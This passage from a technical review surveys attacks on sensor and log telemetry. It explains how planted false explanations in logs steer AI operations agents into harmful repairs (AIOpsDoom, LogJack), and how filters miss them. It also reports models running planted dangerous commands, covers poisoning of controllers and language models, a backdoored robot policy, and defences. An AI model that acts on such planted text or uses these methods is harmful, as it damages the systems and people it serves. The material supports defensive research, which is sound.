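The bound depends on how many sensors give false readings, and one attack may falsify several. Suppose the three speeds come from the wheels, a satellite-navigation receiver and an inertial unit corrected using data from the same receiver. False satellite signals can then change two of the readings to 35, making the majority wrong. For this attack, the car has only two independent sensors, which is too few to tolerate even one false reading.

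Both halves of a stereo camera share the same weakness because both see the stripes on the van. Running a conventional algorithm and a neural network on the images would not provide an independent check either, since the Florida team found the same flaw in both. LiDAR or radar would be a better check because it measures distance without matching patterns between images.

Adding more LiDARs may not help much. Sato and colleagues point out that LiDARs interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so probably only one will cover each area. An attacker could also aim several laser devices at the same car. Combining LiDAR with cameras and radar is more promising, but researchers have found attacks on those sensors too, and every additional sensor costs money and may give attackers another target.

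A false signal is sometimes easier to recognise than to correct. Sato and colleagues say the removal attack leaves a scatter of random points that should not be hard to detect. Detecting the scatter would not reveal what was behind it, but the car could slow down, as a human driver would in fog.

### Finding out which sensor is under attack

A car that notices that its sensors disagree has to decide which one to switch off. Andersson and Dán tested their method of small test movements, which was poorly suited to an insulin pump, on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. The cart has three sensors: a wheel encoder that measures position and speed, a camera that measures position and the pole's angle, and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and how fast the pole is turning.

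The controller combines these into estimates of position, speed, angle and turning rate. Each estimate has its own alarm, and the method uses the pattern of alarms to infer which sensor is under attack. For example, the encoder contributes to both position and speed, so it is the simplest explanation if only those two alarms go off. The detector raises a false alarm less than 5% of the time, and the method assumes that it misses 30% of attacks. If each sensor had a 1% chance of being under attack before any alarms went off (an invented figure), this pattern would raise the probability of an attack on the encoder to about 65%, treating the alarms as independent. Most of the remaining probability is the chance that both alarms are false.

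When a sensor's reliability is uncertain, the controller can test it. It estimates the cart's state with and without that sensor, then chooses the push whose predicted effects differ most between the two estimates, excluding any push that would be unsafe under either. After the push, it checks which prediction was closer to the readings. This works only if the effect of a push depends on the state, as it does for the cart, where the pole's response varies with its angle.

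Andersson and Dán compared two versions of their method with five others. One had no defence, and three were filters that give less weight to suspicious readings. The fifth ignored all the sensors after an alarm and relied on prediction. It was also given the time when the attack ended, which is an unrealistic advantage. They ran 50 ten-second simulations of each scenario, and a run failed if the pole fell.

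Some of the five rival methods survived a half-second attack on the encoder, but all of them failed every time in the longer attacks, because their predictions drifted while the false readings continued. Both versions of the new method failed much less often, because they switched off only the suspect sensors and let the controller keep using the others. The version that made test pushes did better than the one that relied on alarms alone, especially when the attack involved several sensors. In one scenario, the attack on the encoder ended while another on the inertial unit continued, and the version with test pushes stopped flagging the encoder sooner than the version without them.

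For two seconds of that scenario, two of the three sensors gave false readings at once. This is consistent with the one-half bound, which concerns what a controller can guarantee against the worst attack. The simulated attacker added fixed offsets without choosing them to agree with each other or avoid the alarms. An attacker who raised the offsets slowly, as in the insulin example, could avoid triggering the alarms and leave the method with little information to use. Andersson and Dán have not yet tested it on a real vehicle.

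## IT operations agents: false explanations planted in logs

Companies have begun to use language models to help run their servers. When something breaks, the model reads the logs, looks for the cause and suggests a repair. Some of the text in those logs comes from strangers, because software logs a failed request together with the text that the visitor sent.

The attacks below ran on test copies of web applications or on prepared logs, never on a company's live system.

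### From an alert to a repair

Engineers call the use of AI for IT operations "AIOps". An operations agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a program that fetches logs or a command line on the server. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works. An alert activates the agent, for example when a website has returned too many errors in the last minute. The agent then requests telemetry, usually over several rounds. Logs are text records of single events, and metrics are numbers measured over time, such as memory use. Traces record the path of one request through the many small programs that make up a modern website. Finally, the agent names a cause and a repair. Depending on the company, an engineer or an agent carries out the repair.

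The log of a failed login includes the user name, because engineers need it to investigate the failure. A visitor can type a whole sentence in place of a name, and the agent may later read that sentence in the log.

Strict formatting rules stop older log-injection attacks, which used special characters to forge or cut off log entries, but the rules allow a false explanation written as an ordinary sentence in the user-name field.

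### A false cause and a harmful repair

Pasquini and colleagues assume an attacker who has no special access and knows nothing about the agent or the company's internal systems. Their attack program, AIOpsDoom, explores the website as a visitor would and lists the places that accept input. It then sends faulty requests with the planted text in as many of those places as possible, because the attacker cannot see which ones the software logs. On SocialNet, a test version of a social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry records containing the text. The errors these requests cause can also set off the alert that activates the agent. In the main experiments, the alert required more than 100 errors within 60 seconds.

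The attacker plants a plausible but false explanation of the errors, along with a matching repair that would weaken the system. For example, the attacker might blame the errors on an outdated web server and recommend an upgrade from a source they control. The planted text contains no order to ignore earlier instructions, and the agent continues to work on its owner's task. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking because the attacker offers the agent an easy way to complete that task.

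In one run on SocialNet, the agent checked network and memory figures before it fetched the web server's log, which contained the planted text. It then adopted the false cause and the harmful repair. Its report gave the exact version of the server software, which the attacker had not supplied. True details like this make the diagnosis more convincing to an engineer who has to approve the repair.

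### Results of 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on three applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents: SocialNet, HotelReservation and the online shop AstronomyShop. They ran two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash adds supervision of the workflow and can take past failures into account. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, go back to a program version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. The team ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent design, model and goal five times.

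| What varied | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet | 97% |
| | AstronomyShop | 92% |
| | HotelReservation | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Language model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Malicious software source | 88% |
| | Weaker security setting | 88% |
| | Vulnerable older version | 93% |

The average success rate was 90%. A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the one the attacker intended, so the figure measures harmful decisions, not completed break-ins. Another language model judged whether the repairs matched. The team checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no mistakes. DigiconAsia reported a rate of 89.2% for tests on SocialNet and HotelReservation alone.

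The 82% for HotelReservation conflicts with the 13 failed runs out of 60 in the paper's analysis of failures, which would make the rate 78%. But the overall average and the breakdowns by agent, model and repair all fit 162 successes in 180 trials, or 18 failures. Subtracting the failures on the other two applications leaves 11 for HotelReservation, which gives 82%. The discrepancy is two runs and hardly affects the conclusion.

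HotelReservation was the hardest target because outsiders could add text only to its traces, as part of a web address. Web addresses replace spaces and many punctuation marks with codes, which made the planted text hard to read. In six of the 13 failed attacks, the agent ignored the text or followed it only in part. In four, the text never reached the agent, and in three, the agent recognised the attack. AstronomyShop produces a lot of telemetry that outsiders cannot influence, so in four of the five failed attacks on it, the agent never saw the planted text.

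GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at detecting that the log entries made no sense, but Flash with GPT-4.1 still chose the harmful repair in 82% of trials. When this combination ran on a schedule, with no alert to indicate a problem, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs. An attacker needs only one success and can try again, although repetition helps less if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as garbled text.

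### Why open commands fail more often

An ordinary prompt injection tells the model to abandon its task and do something else. Pasquini and colleagues combined each of ten standard injection phrases with the same harmful repair and ran each three times against GPT-4o with the ReAct agent on SocialNet, the setup in which their own attack worked best. None succeeded, though with only about 30 runs the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. The agent called the text malicious in 53.6% of runs and ignored it in 42.9%. These percentages fit 28 runs better than 30.

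*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found a similar pattern in security logs. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify synthetic log entries as harmless or malicious, summarise them, or recommend a response. Each test included 120 records of attacks with planted text in one field. In the classification task, a direct order to ignore instructions and call the entry harmless never worked, but a false note from a supposed administrator worked in 68% of cases. For summaries, the most effective text imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict.

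They also tested three defences. The first marked the fields as untrusted data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases from the input. The third used the marking without the filter and limited the model to a few fixed answers.

| Planted text and task | No defence | Marked as untrusted | Phrase filter | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False administrator note, classification | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
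| False end of log, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Average of all texts and tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers prevents it from repeating the attacker's words, but it still reads them and may choose the wrong answer. Summaries were vulnerable partly because the model could leave out the attack without calling the entry harmless. A monitor that searches the output for the word "harmless" would miss almost all of these cases.

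### Why prompt-injection filters miss the text

Several companies sell or publish filters that check text for prompt injections before it reaches a model. Pasquini and colleagues ran three such filters on every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed all of the planted explanations. DataSentinel, a research method trained against simulated attackers, caught 15% of them. None of the filters raised a false alarm.

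These filters look for text written to take control of the model. The planted text instead makes a claim about a server and suggests a repair, as genuine error messages and manuals also do. To recognise it as an attack, a filter would need information showing that the claim is false or the repair harmful on that particular system. Similarly, a range check on glucose readings cannot detect a false reading that falls within the range.

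The format of logs also makes injections harder to detect. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 texts in realistic cloud logs and error reports. Azure's filter caught one, Google Cloud's caught none, and an open-source classifier caught one but flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter did not inspect the data that tools returned to the agent. According to Shah, all the filters detected the same texts outside the logs. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made the planted text look to the filters like part of an ordinary report.

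### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old by the field's standards, but in April 2026 Shah tested eight models, including two released that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model acted as a debugging agent that could read logs and issue commands, which the test program intercepted. Each model read 32 attack logs and ten harmless logs five times each, which made 160 attack trials per model. The first two columns show how often a model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. The other two show how often it issued any dangerous command when allowed to make repairs.

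| Model | Planted command, repairs allowed | Planted command, told only to report | Any dangerous command, attack logs | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
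| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Sonnet never ran a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the harmless ones, so the planted text may still have influenced it. Opus issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on attack logs, which suggests a general tendency rather than an effect of the attack. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns that had not been validated, so the last two columns are less reliable than the first.

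Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. In one case, Gemini removed an obviously suspicious web address from a planted command but ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system, or would have if it had not been intercepted. Llama often ran commands it found in harmless logs, such as the steps of an already completed repair, and could therefore do harm even without an attacker.

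These results do not show how the 2026 models would respond to Pasquini and colleagues' attack. Shah's planted texts name a specific command, even when they disguise it as a company procedure. The disguise mattered, since GPT-4o refused one obvious command in all five trials and ran one disguised command in all five. A false explanation without a command might be harder to recognise. Telling an agent only to report also offers less protection than the table suggests, because Shah counted commands but not recommendations, and the agent can still recommend a harmful repair to an engineer.

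### AIOpsShield

Pasquini and colleagues propose to remove outsiders' text from the telemetry before the agent reads it, without trying to judge whether the text is malicious. This is a form of sanitization. Their program, AIOpsShield, relies on the regular structure of telemetry. A failed login, for instance, always produces the same sentence with a different name and time. Before the agent goes into service, the defender prepares the program in four steps:

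1. The program lists the places where the application accepts input, using the same explorer as AIOpsDoom. Engineers can add any that it missed.
2. It sends requests with a unique marker string in every field that an outsider could fill.
3. It searches all the stored logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including versions with different capitalisation or a common encoding.
4. For each kind of record that contains the marker, it derives a template, which separates the fixed wording from the variable parts and labels the part with the marker as untrusted.

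A language model writes the templates for loosely structured logs. The program replaces the marker with five different random strings and asks the model for one template that matches all five records, so that the template doesn't fit only the marker. It then tests the template and returns any error to the model for correction. No outsider's text is present at this stage, so an attacker cannot influence the templates. Pasquini and colleagues still advise engineers to check the templates by hand.

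When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the untrusted parts with labels. For example, if an attacker tries to log in with a false explanation as the username, the agent sees a failed login by User#12. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user has failed to log in 40 times. Engineers can read the original logs, because the program changes only the agent's copy.

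The preparation produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. When the team then repeated its attacks, none succeeded. AIOpsShield removes the whole field whatever it contains, whereas the phrase filter that Pandey and Bhujang tested had to recognise suspicious wording and so let some attacks through.

### Limits of sanitization

The repeated attacks were a weak test of whether AIOpsShield finds every untrusted field, because it finds them with AIOpsDoom's own explorer and request generator, and the team then used AIOpsDoom to attack it. A field that AIOpsDoom could not reach would have been missing from both the templates and the attack. The result does show that the templates work on the fields AIOpsDoom found.

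A record that matches no template reaches the agent unchanged, so an attacker needs only one missed field. If an application has 84 kinds of record that outsiders can influence, and the preparation has an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is 57%. A software update can also add new kinds of record, so the defender has to repeat the preparation after each release. Pasquini and colleagues reply that defenders have the advantage, because they can read the source code and usually know more about the application than an attacker does. They acknowledge that some telemetry may be too unstructured for a template and that an automatically written template may not fit every possible input.

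Sanitization can also remove information that the agent needs. For example, if orders fail whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, the original log might show failures for O'Brien and D'Angelo. The agent sees only User#3 and User#8, so it cannot tell what the two names have in common.

To test whether sanitization makes the agent less effective, Pasquini and colleagues gave the Flash agent 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each, without any attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs with the original telemetry and 17 with sanitized telemetry, a difference they consider insignificant. But all 12 tasks involved one of two faults, a wrong network port or a missing database user, and neither depends on what visitors type. In five of the tasks, the agent failed every time even with the original telemetry, so sanitization could not have lowered its score on them.

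An average can also hide losses on particular cases. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models investigate intrusions with different sets of logs. When the models had logs only from individual machines, the average share of the attackers' actions that they documented fell by just 1.6 percentage points. Yet the models no longer cited enough evidence for 35.5% of the actions they had documented before, although the remaining logs still contained that evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues removed whole log sources rather than words within them, so this is only an indirect warning about sanitization.

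The problem is more serious in security work, where Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to also apply. The web address an intruder sends may contain both the false explanation and the only evidence of the break-in, so replacing the address with a label would hide both from the agent.

AIOpsShield also leaves numbers in place. An attacker can still send thousands of bad requests, and the agent will detect a real rise in errors. If the agent tends to respond to such a rise by restoring the previous software version, an attacker could cause errors just after a security update and get the update removed without planting any text. Logs, metrics and traces would all be consistent because the requests took place. Falsified usage figures can mislead a building's climate controller in a similar way. Pasquini and colleagues accept that planted text may not be the only way to manipulate an agent,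 and note that AIOpsShield cannot stop an attacker who has tampered with the agent's tools or other inputs.

They did not test an attacker who knows the templates and looks for gaps in them, and nobody seems to have published such a test since. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) repeats the finding that sanitization blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. Caution is warranted until someone runs an adaptive test, because adaptive attackers got past all eight defences against injected text examined in a study that Shah cites.

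### Attacks on learned network defenders

Researchers had already falsified telemetry to mislead reinforcement-learning programs that defend computer networks. These programs read signals such as alerts and choose actions such as disconnecting a machine. Pasquini and colleagues describe two such studies. In 2021, Molina-Markham and colleagues showed that tampering with telemetry could indirectly poison such a program. In 2025, Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas studied how an attacker could steer one by changing or inventing logs and alerts.

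Both studies assumed an intruder who had already taken over part of the network. Suppose a simple defender disconnects whichever machine has the most alerts. The intruder's machine has six and the main database has one. The intruder invents eight more alerts for the database, so the defender disconnects the database and the intruder keeps access to the network. This example fits the same state-adversarial model as the traffic signal.

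Replacing a defender that uses alert counts with a language model may improve the interpretation of unusual incidents, but it also gives outsiders a new way to influence decisions. Someone who can only type text into a website would have little influence on the count-based defender, but can influence a language model because it also processes the words inside each record. This outsider gains far more from a successful deception than an intruder who controls a machine, because the intruder can already do damage directly.

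### Separating outsiders' text from the rest

Some designers now assume from the start that attackers write part of the telemetry. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) built an agent that investigates visits to a decoy, a cloud storage folder that no legitimate user has reason to open. The cloud provider logs the file names a visitor requests and the software name sent with the request, both of which an attacker can choose. A decoy makes the problem worse because it is meant to attract attackers, and a defender is certain to read the text they leave.

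Manivannan and Alharthi propose separating the fields in each record that the provider generates from those that the visitor supplies. The program would group events using only the provider's fields. Before the model reads the visitor's text, the program would shorten it, neutralise special characters and mark it as data. Their prototype groups events this way but does not yet implement the other protections. They compared it with six earlier systems for log analysis, incident response or deception, and found that none treated telemetry as untrusted.

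Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that the marking alone may not be enough. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) therefore also limits what the agent can do. One program screens all text entering and leaving the language model, and another checks each action the model proposes. Like the cap on insulin doses in GlucOS, the second check still works when the model has accepted a false explanation. Its value depends on its rules. A rule can easily forbid deleting a database, but it can't simply forbid upgrading software or returning to an older version, because many legitimate repairs involve these changes. Shah recommends letting agents read freely but requiring a person's approval for any change. However, the agent may add accurate details to a harmful repair, which may make it look credible to the approver.

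### Signed records of state changes

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) replaces ordinary logs with short records of what changed, such as a payment service going from ready to degraded. Each record has fixed fields with defined types. Longer text, such as error messages and request contents, goes into a separate store. The agent sees only a reference to this text and must explicitly request it. This design keeps the text out of the agent's view by default, whereas AIOpsShield tries to find and remove every untrusted field.

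The records also form a chain that reveals tampering. The sending software groups them into batches and computes a short fingerprint for each one. In simplified form,

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, m_k)$$

where $m_k$ is a digest of the records in batch $k$, $h_{k-1}$ is the previous batch's fingerprint, and $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The software signs each fingerprint. If someone alters batch 5, its fingerprint no longer matches the signature or the value that went into batch 6. Deleting the last few batches would leave a valid but shorter chain, so the collecting computer regularly saves the latest fingerprint elsewhere. In 500 tests, He and Yu changed, removed or cut off stored records, and the system detected the tampering every time.

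The chain also helps an agent decide whether missing evidence means that nothing happened. With ordinary telemetry, the agents wrongly suspected a healthy service in 26.7% of 60 test questions. With complete chains, the system correctly confirmed in all 60 cases that the records contained no such fault. When He and Yu interrupted the network, the system reported that records were missing.

They then planted 50 texts in web requests and error messages and counted how often each model accepted them.

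| Telemetry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text logs | 39 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Structured logs | 31 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Typed records with separate text | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The two versions of the new format that He and Yu tested gave the same result. Both models date from 2024. Their example is an open command to ignore earlier instructions and report that the system is healthy. Such commands rarely or never worked for Pasquini and colleagues or for Pandey and Bhujang, so the results conflict on how dangerous these commands are. The attacker's goal may matter, since an agent might report good news more readily than install suspicious software, but the studies also used different instructions and tools.

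In 48 of the 50 trials with Claude, the agent diagnosed the fault without opening the separate text. It opened the text in the other two, and the warning marks around the text were enough to protect it. Those two trials are the only evidence of how well the marks work. A harder fault might require the agent to read error messages more often, and a false explanation might mislead it even though a command did not. He and Yu acknowledge that the marks do not formally guarantee protection. On their 120 simulated faults, keeping text separate did not reduce accuracy. Claude's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.87 with structured logs to 0.95 with the more elaborate version of the new format.

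A signature proves which software made a record and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the software recorded everything that happened, and He and Yu exclude attackers who control the sending computer or have stolen its key. A signature also does not show that a visitor's text is true. If someone enters a false explanation as a user name, the system will still sign a record of the failed login and a fingerprint of the text. The defence against that attack is to keep the text away from the agent, which works only if developers never copy such text into one of the ordinary fields.

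## Building climate control: controllers fitted to falsified records

A heating controller can receive accurate readings and still overheat a building if its engineers tuned it on false records. The attacker needs access to the records only once, before the controller goes into service. Because the live telemetry is accurate, checking it for false readings will not reveal the cause.

All the poisoned controllers of buildings and machines below ran in simulation. Researchers did test one backdoor on a real robot.

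### Computing a controller directly from records

Engineers traditionally build a model of a system, then design a controller for that model. In data-driven control, a program computes the controller directly from recorded inputs, such as heater settings, and the outputs that followed, such as room temperatures. This saves work when the physics is hard to write down.

One such method, Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning (VRFT), dates from 2002. The engineer specifies how the finished system should respond, for example by closing half the gap between the room's temperature and its target at every step. Suppose one record shows the room at 18 °C, the heater at 40%, and the next reading at 19 °C. A system that closes half the gap would have warmed the room from 18 °C to 19 °C if the target had been 20 °C. The program therefore treats the record as an example of running the heater at 40% when the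 room is 2 degrees below its target.

The program converts every record in this way and finds the controller settings $\theta$ that best reproduce the recorded commands:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \big(u_t - K_\theta e_t\big)^2$$

Here $u_t$ is the recorded command, $e_t$ is the gap to the implied target, and $K_\theta e_t$ is the command a controller with settings $\theta$ would have given.

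An attacker who changes the recorded 40% to 20% halves the heat the controller learns to supply per degree. Changing the second temperature from 19 to 20 °C has the same effect, because the implied target becomes 22 °C and the gap becomes 4 degrees.

### What one false record can do

Suppose heater settings of 1, 2 and 3 warmed a room by 2, 4 and 6 degrees. The records (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) give a gain of 2 degrees per unit. An attacker changes the last record to (3, 3). The least-squares gain is now

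$$\hat g = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{2+8+9}{1+4+9} \approx 1.36$$

To warm the room by 10 degrees, the controller sets the heater to 10/1.36, or about 7.4. The true gain is still 2, so the correct setting is 5, and the room warms by about 14.7 degrees.

If the controller then reads the temperature and corrects itself, it still uses the wrong gain. Successive corrections take the rise from 14.7 to 7.8, then 11.1, then 9.5 degrees, and the temperature gradually settles. If the attacker had pushed the learned gain below 1, which is half the true gain, the system would have been unstable, meaning that each correction would have left a larger error than the one before.

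### Small changes that make a controller unstable

In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021), Russo and Proutiere worked out how to poison VRFT. They believed theirs was the first analysis of such attacks on data-driven control. Their attacker can read and alter the records and knows how the engineer will compute the controller from them, but knows nothing about the machine. A search program alternately changes the recorded commands and the recorded outputs until the controller fits the unaltered data as badly as possible. A limit on the total change keeps the false records close to the true ones.

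They tried this on a simulated flexible transmission, a standard test problem in control engineering, using 512 records collected while the commands varied at random. The table shows how often the resulting controller made the system unstable.

| Change to recorded commands | Outputs changed by 1% | Outputs changed by 3.7% | Outputs changed by 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
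| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

Random noise amounting to 20% of the commands had little effect. If the attacker adds $a$ to the commands and leaves the outputs alone, the fitted settings shift by

$$\Delta\theta = (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top a$$

where the matrix $\Phi$ depends only on the recorded outputs and the desired response. Random changes mostly cancel in this sum, while an attacker who knows $\Phi$ can choose changes that add up. With no limit on $a$, the attacker can produce any settings at all.

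The first row of the table suggests a simple defence. The operator issued the commands, so they can keep a separate copy of them, and Russo and Proutiere likewise suggest strict checks on the recorded inputs. But the zeros do not prove that false outputs alone are harmless, because their attacker was trying to worsen the fit, not to cause instability. These two aims can conflict. When the test used a single on-off pulse and the attacker changed the commands by 20%, instability fell from 47.1% to 1.6% as the limit on output changes rose from 1% to 5.7%.

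Engineers vary the commands widely during such tests because this makes the fit more precise. In theory, it also means the attacker must change the records more to shift the settings. But the highest rates of instability came from the test with random commands, and the paper does not establish whether informative data help the attacker.

### The KTH Live-In Lab study

Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021), in *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, used the same attack on a climate controller. They ran the study on a detailed simulation of one of the four experimental apartments in the Live-In Lab, a residential building at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The controller, a standard PID design with three adjustable numbers, varied the flow of ventilation air to hold the living room at 21 °C.

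To collect records, the team varied the airflow at random in the empty simulated apartment in winter and took a reading every nine minutes. They tested sets of 100 and 1,000 records, with either moderate changes in airflow or extreme ones that often hit the limits of the ventilation. They repeated each combination 50 times and ran every controller for two simulated weeks with one person living there. With honest records, the average temperature error was between 0.08 and 0.13 °C in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, which used 100 records and extreme changes, the average error was 0.70 °C and 16% of the controllers performed poorly.

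The attacker then altered the records, in one example changing the airflow by 10% and the temperatures by 20%. These percentages apply after a filtering step that removes the constant part of each signal, so 20% means a fifth of the temperature's fluctuations rather than a fifth of the temperature itself. The paper's graphs show much larger temperature errors and oscillations after the attack, which Russo and colleagues describe as a substantial loss of performance. Controllers fitted to records with extreme changes lost the most performance.

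A thousand records gave less protection than a hundred when the airflow changes were moderate. This may be because a larger data set gave the attacker more numbers to alter, since the limit on the attack was a percentage of the whole data set. More data would help against an attacker who can falsify only a fixed number of records.

### True records of a disturbed system

Attackers sometimes need data too. Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, describe a defence that misleads an attacker who is learning how to disturb a system. The attacker can measure the system's state $x$ but does not know its dynamics, and wants to find the most effective attack of the form $a = Kx$. The attacker's objective is

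$$\max_K \int_0^\infty \big(x^\top Q x - a^\top R a\big)\, dt$$

which rewards deviations from normal and charges for effort. While the attacker gathers data, the defender secretly adds a control signal $u = \Lambda x$. The attacker then learns the best attack on the altered system, and the defender removes the signal.

In the paper's simplest example, the system follows $\dot{x} = -x + u + a$, so it returns to zero by itself. If the attacker puts little enough weight on saving effort, the best attack would make the system unstable. During the observation period, the defender adds $u = -4.1x$, which makes the system return to zero about five times as fast. A strong attack would then achieve little for the effort, so the attacker learns the mild one $a = 0.2x$. When the defender removes the extra signal, the system under this attack follows $\dot{x} = -0.8x$, which is slower than normal but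 stable. The deception required a large temporary signal, about four times as strong as the system's own tendency to return.

The benefit also depends on how dangerous the attack would have been. In a simulated aircraft, an attacker with a small penalty on effort learned a destabilising attack from honest data and a harmless one from falsified data. When the penalty was three times as large, the attack learned from honest data was so weak that deception reduced the aircraft's total squared deviation by only 4%. The defender must know the system's dynamics and at least roughly what the attacker wants.

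Fotiadis and colleagues point out that the roles can be swapped, with an attacker disturbing a system while its owner learns to control it, and they say this version is mathematically easier. In the heated room from the first section, the true heat-loss figure was 0.1. If an attacker keeps a window open throughout the test, the room loses heat twice as fast and the controller learns a figure of 0.2. Once the window is closed, the room settles at 22.8 °C instead of 21 °C. Every record in the archive is true, so encryption, signatures and plausibility checks would not reveal the attack.

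### Backdoored robot policies

A backdoored policy works normally until its trigger appears, whereas the controllers above are wrong whenever they run. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a backdoored policy for the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a LiDAR. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained the policy in a simulator and then ran it on the real robot indoors.

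The researchers first trained an ordinary policy, then retrained it to add a backdoor. In each batch of simulated driving, they selected the 5% of steps where the result differed most from the predicted result, since these steps influence learning most. They pasted a small square patch into the lower part of the camera image at those steps and trained the policy to respond with an action they had chosen, such as turning right or driving towards an obstacle. On the real robot, the trigger was a printed patch on the floor.

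| Version of the attack | Reached the goal, no patch | Took the attacker's action, patch in view |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.1% | – |
| Full method, 5% of steps | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| One fixed patch design | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| Steps chosen at random | 90.2% | 51.6% |
| No simulated changes in lighting or angle | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Full method, 10% of steps | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| Full method, 15% of steps | 81.6% | 89.4% |

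The robot's policy receives each image together with 36 LiDAR distances, and the attacker's patch changes only the image. A policy that has learned to respond to the patch beside a wall may therefore not respond to it in the middle of a room. To make the trigger more reliable, the full method trains with many varied patches produced by a generative network, so that the policy responds to a family of designs.

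Huang and colleagues blame the changing LiDAR readings for the fixed patch's poor results. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Training on one design also exposes a policy to less of the variation that printing and room lighting introduce.

The figure of 5% also understates the access the attacker needs. The attack alters images and also adds its own training objective for the selected steps, which someone who could only edit stored records could not do. The method is therefore better suited to a dishonest supplier who trains and sells the policy than to an intruder in a data archive. The study tested no defences.

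### Systems that keep learning from use

Attackers get a new chance each time a system updates itself from its own telemetry. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the hypothetical example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries according to how often each has worked before. An attacker sends false reports that secure libraries failed and that a malicious one succeeded, so the agent begins to recommend the malicious library to other users. The paper argues for better monitoring and reports no experiments.

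Limiting each source's influence would help. Suppose, for example, that 200 companies have sent 1,000 honest reports on a secure library, with a success rate of 95%, and a malicious library works 90% of the time. One attacker sends 200 false failures for the secure library. The secure library's reported success rate falls to 79%, and the agent switches to the malicious one. If the agent instead averages each source's reports and gives every source equal weight, the rate falls only to 94.5%.

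An attacker with 50 accounts would still bring it down to 76%. The limit works only if new accounts are hard to obtain. Similarly, a roadside computer can safely count vehicles only if one radio cannot pose as several vehicles.

Such errors may persist because once the agent stops choosing the secure library, it receives few new reports about that library that could correct the false figure. Occasionally trying the rejected option would provide new evidence.

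Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose three checks on this kind of telemetry. The operator would compare the events that users' software sent with those that arrived, look for a single source behind most of the failures, and log any change to the definition of success. The first check would miss the attacker in the example, because the false reports arrive exactly as sent.

### How many false records an attacker needs

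*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, October 2025) reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attacker did not need more poisoned documents.

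This result probably does not hold for a fitted gain. Suppose the archive contains 100 copies of each of the original three heater records, and the attacker again changes one (3, 6) to (3, 3). The gain is 1.994, and the room overshoots its 10-degree rise by only 0.03 degrees. To do the original damage, the attacker has to change all 100 copies of (3, 6), or change one of them to (3, −294), which any range check would reject.

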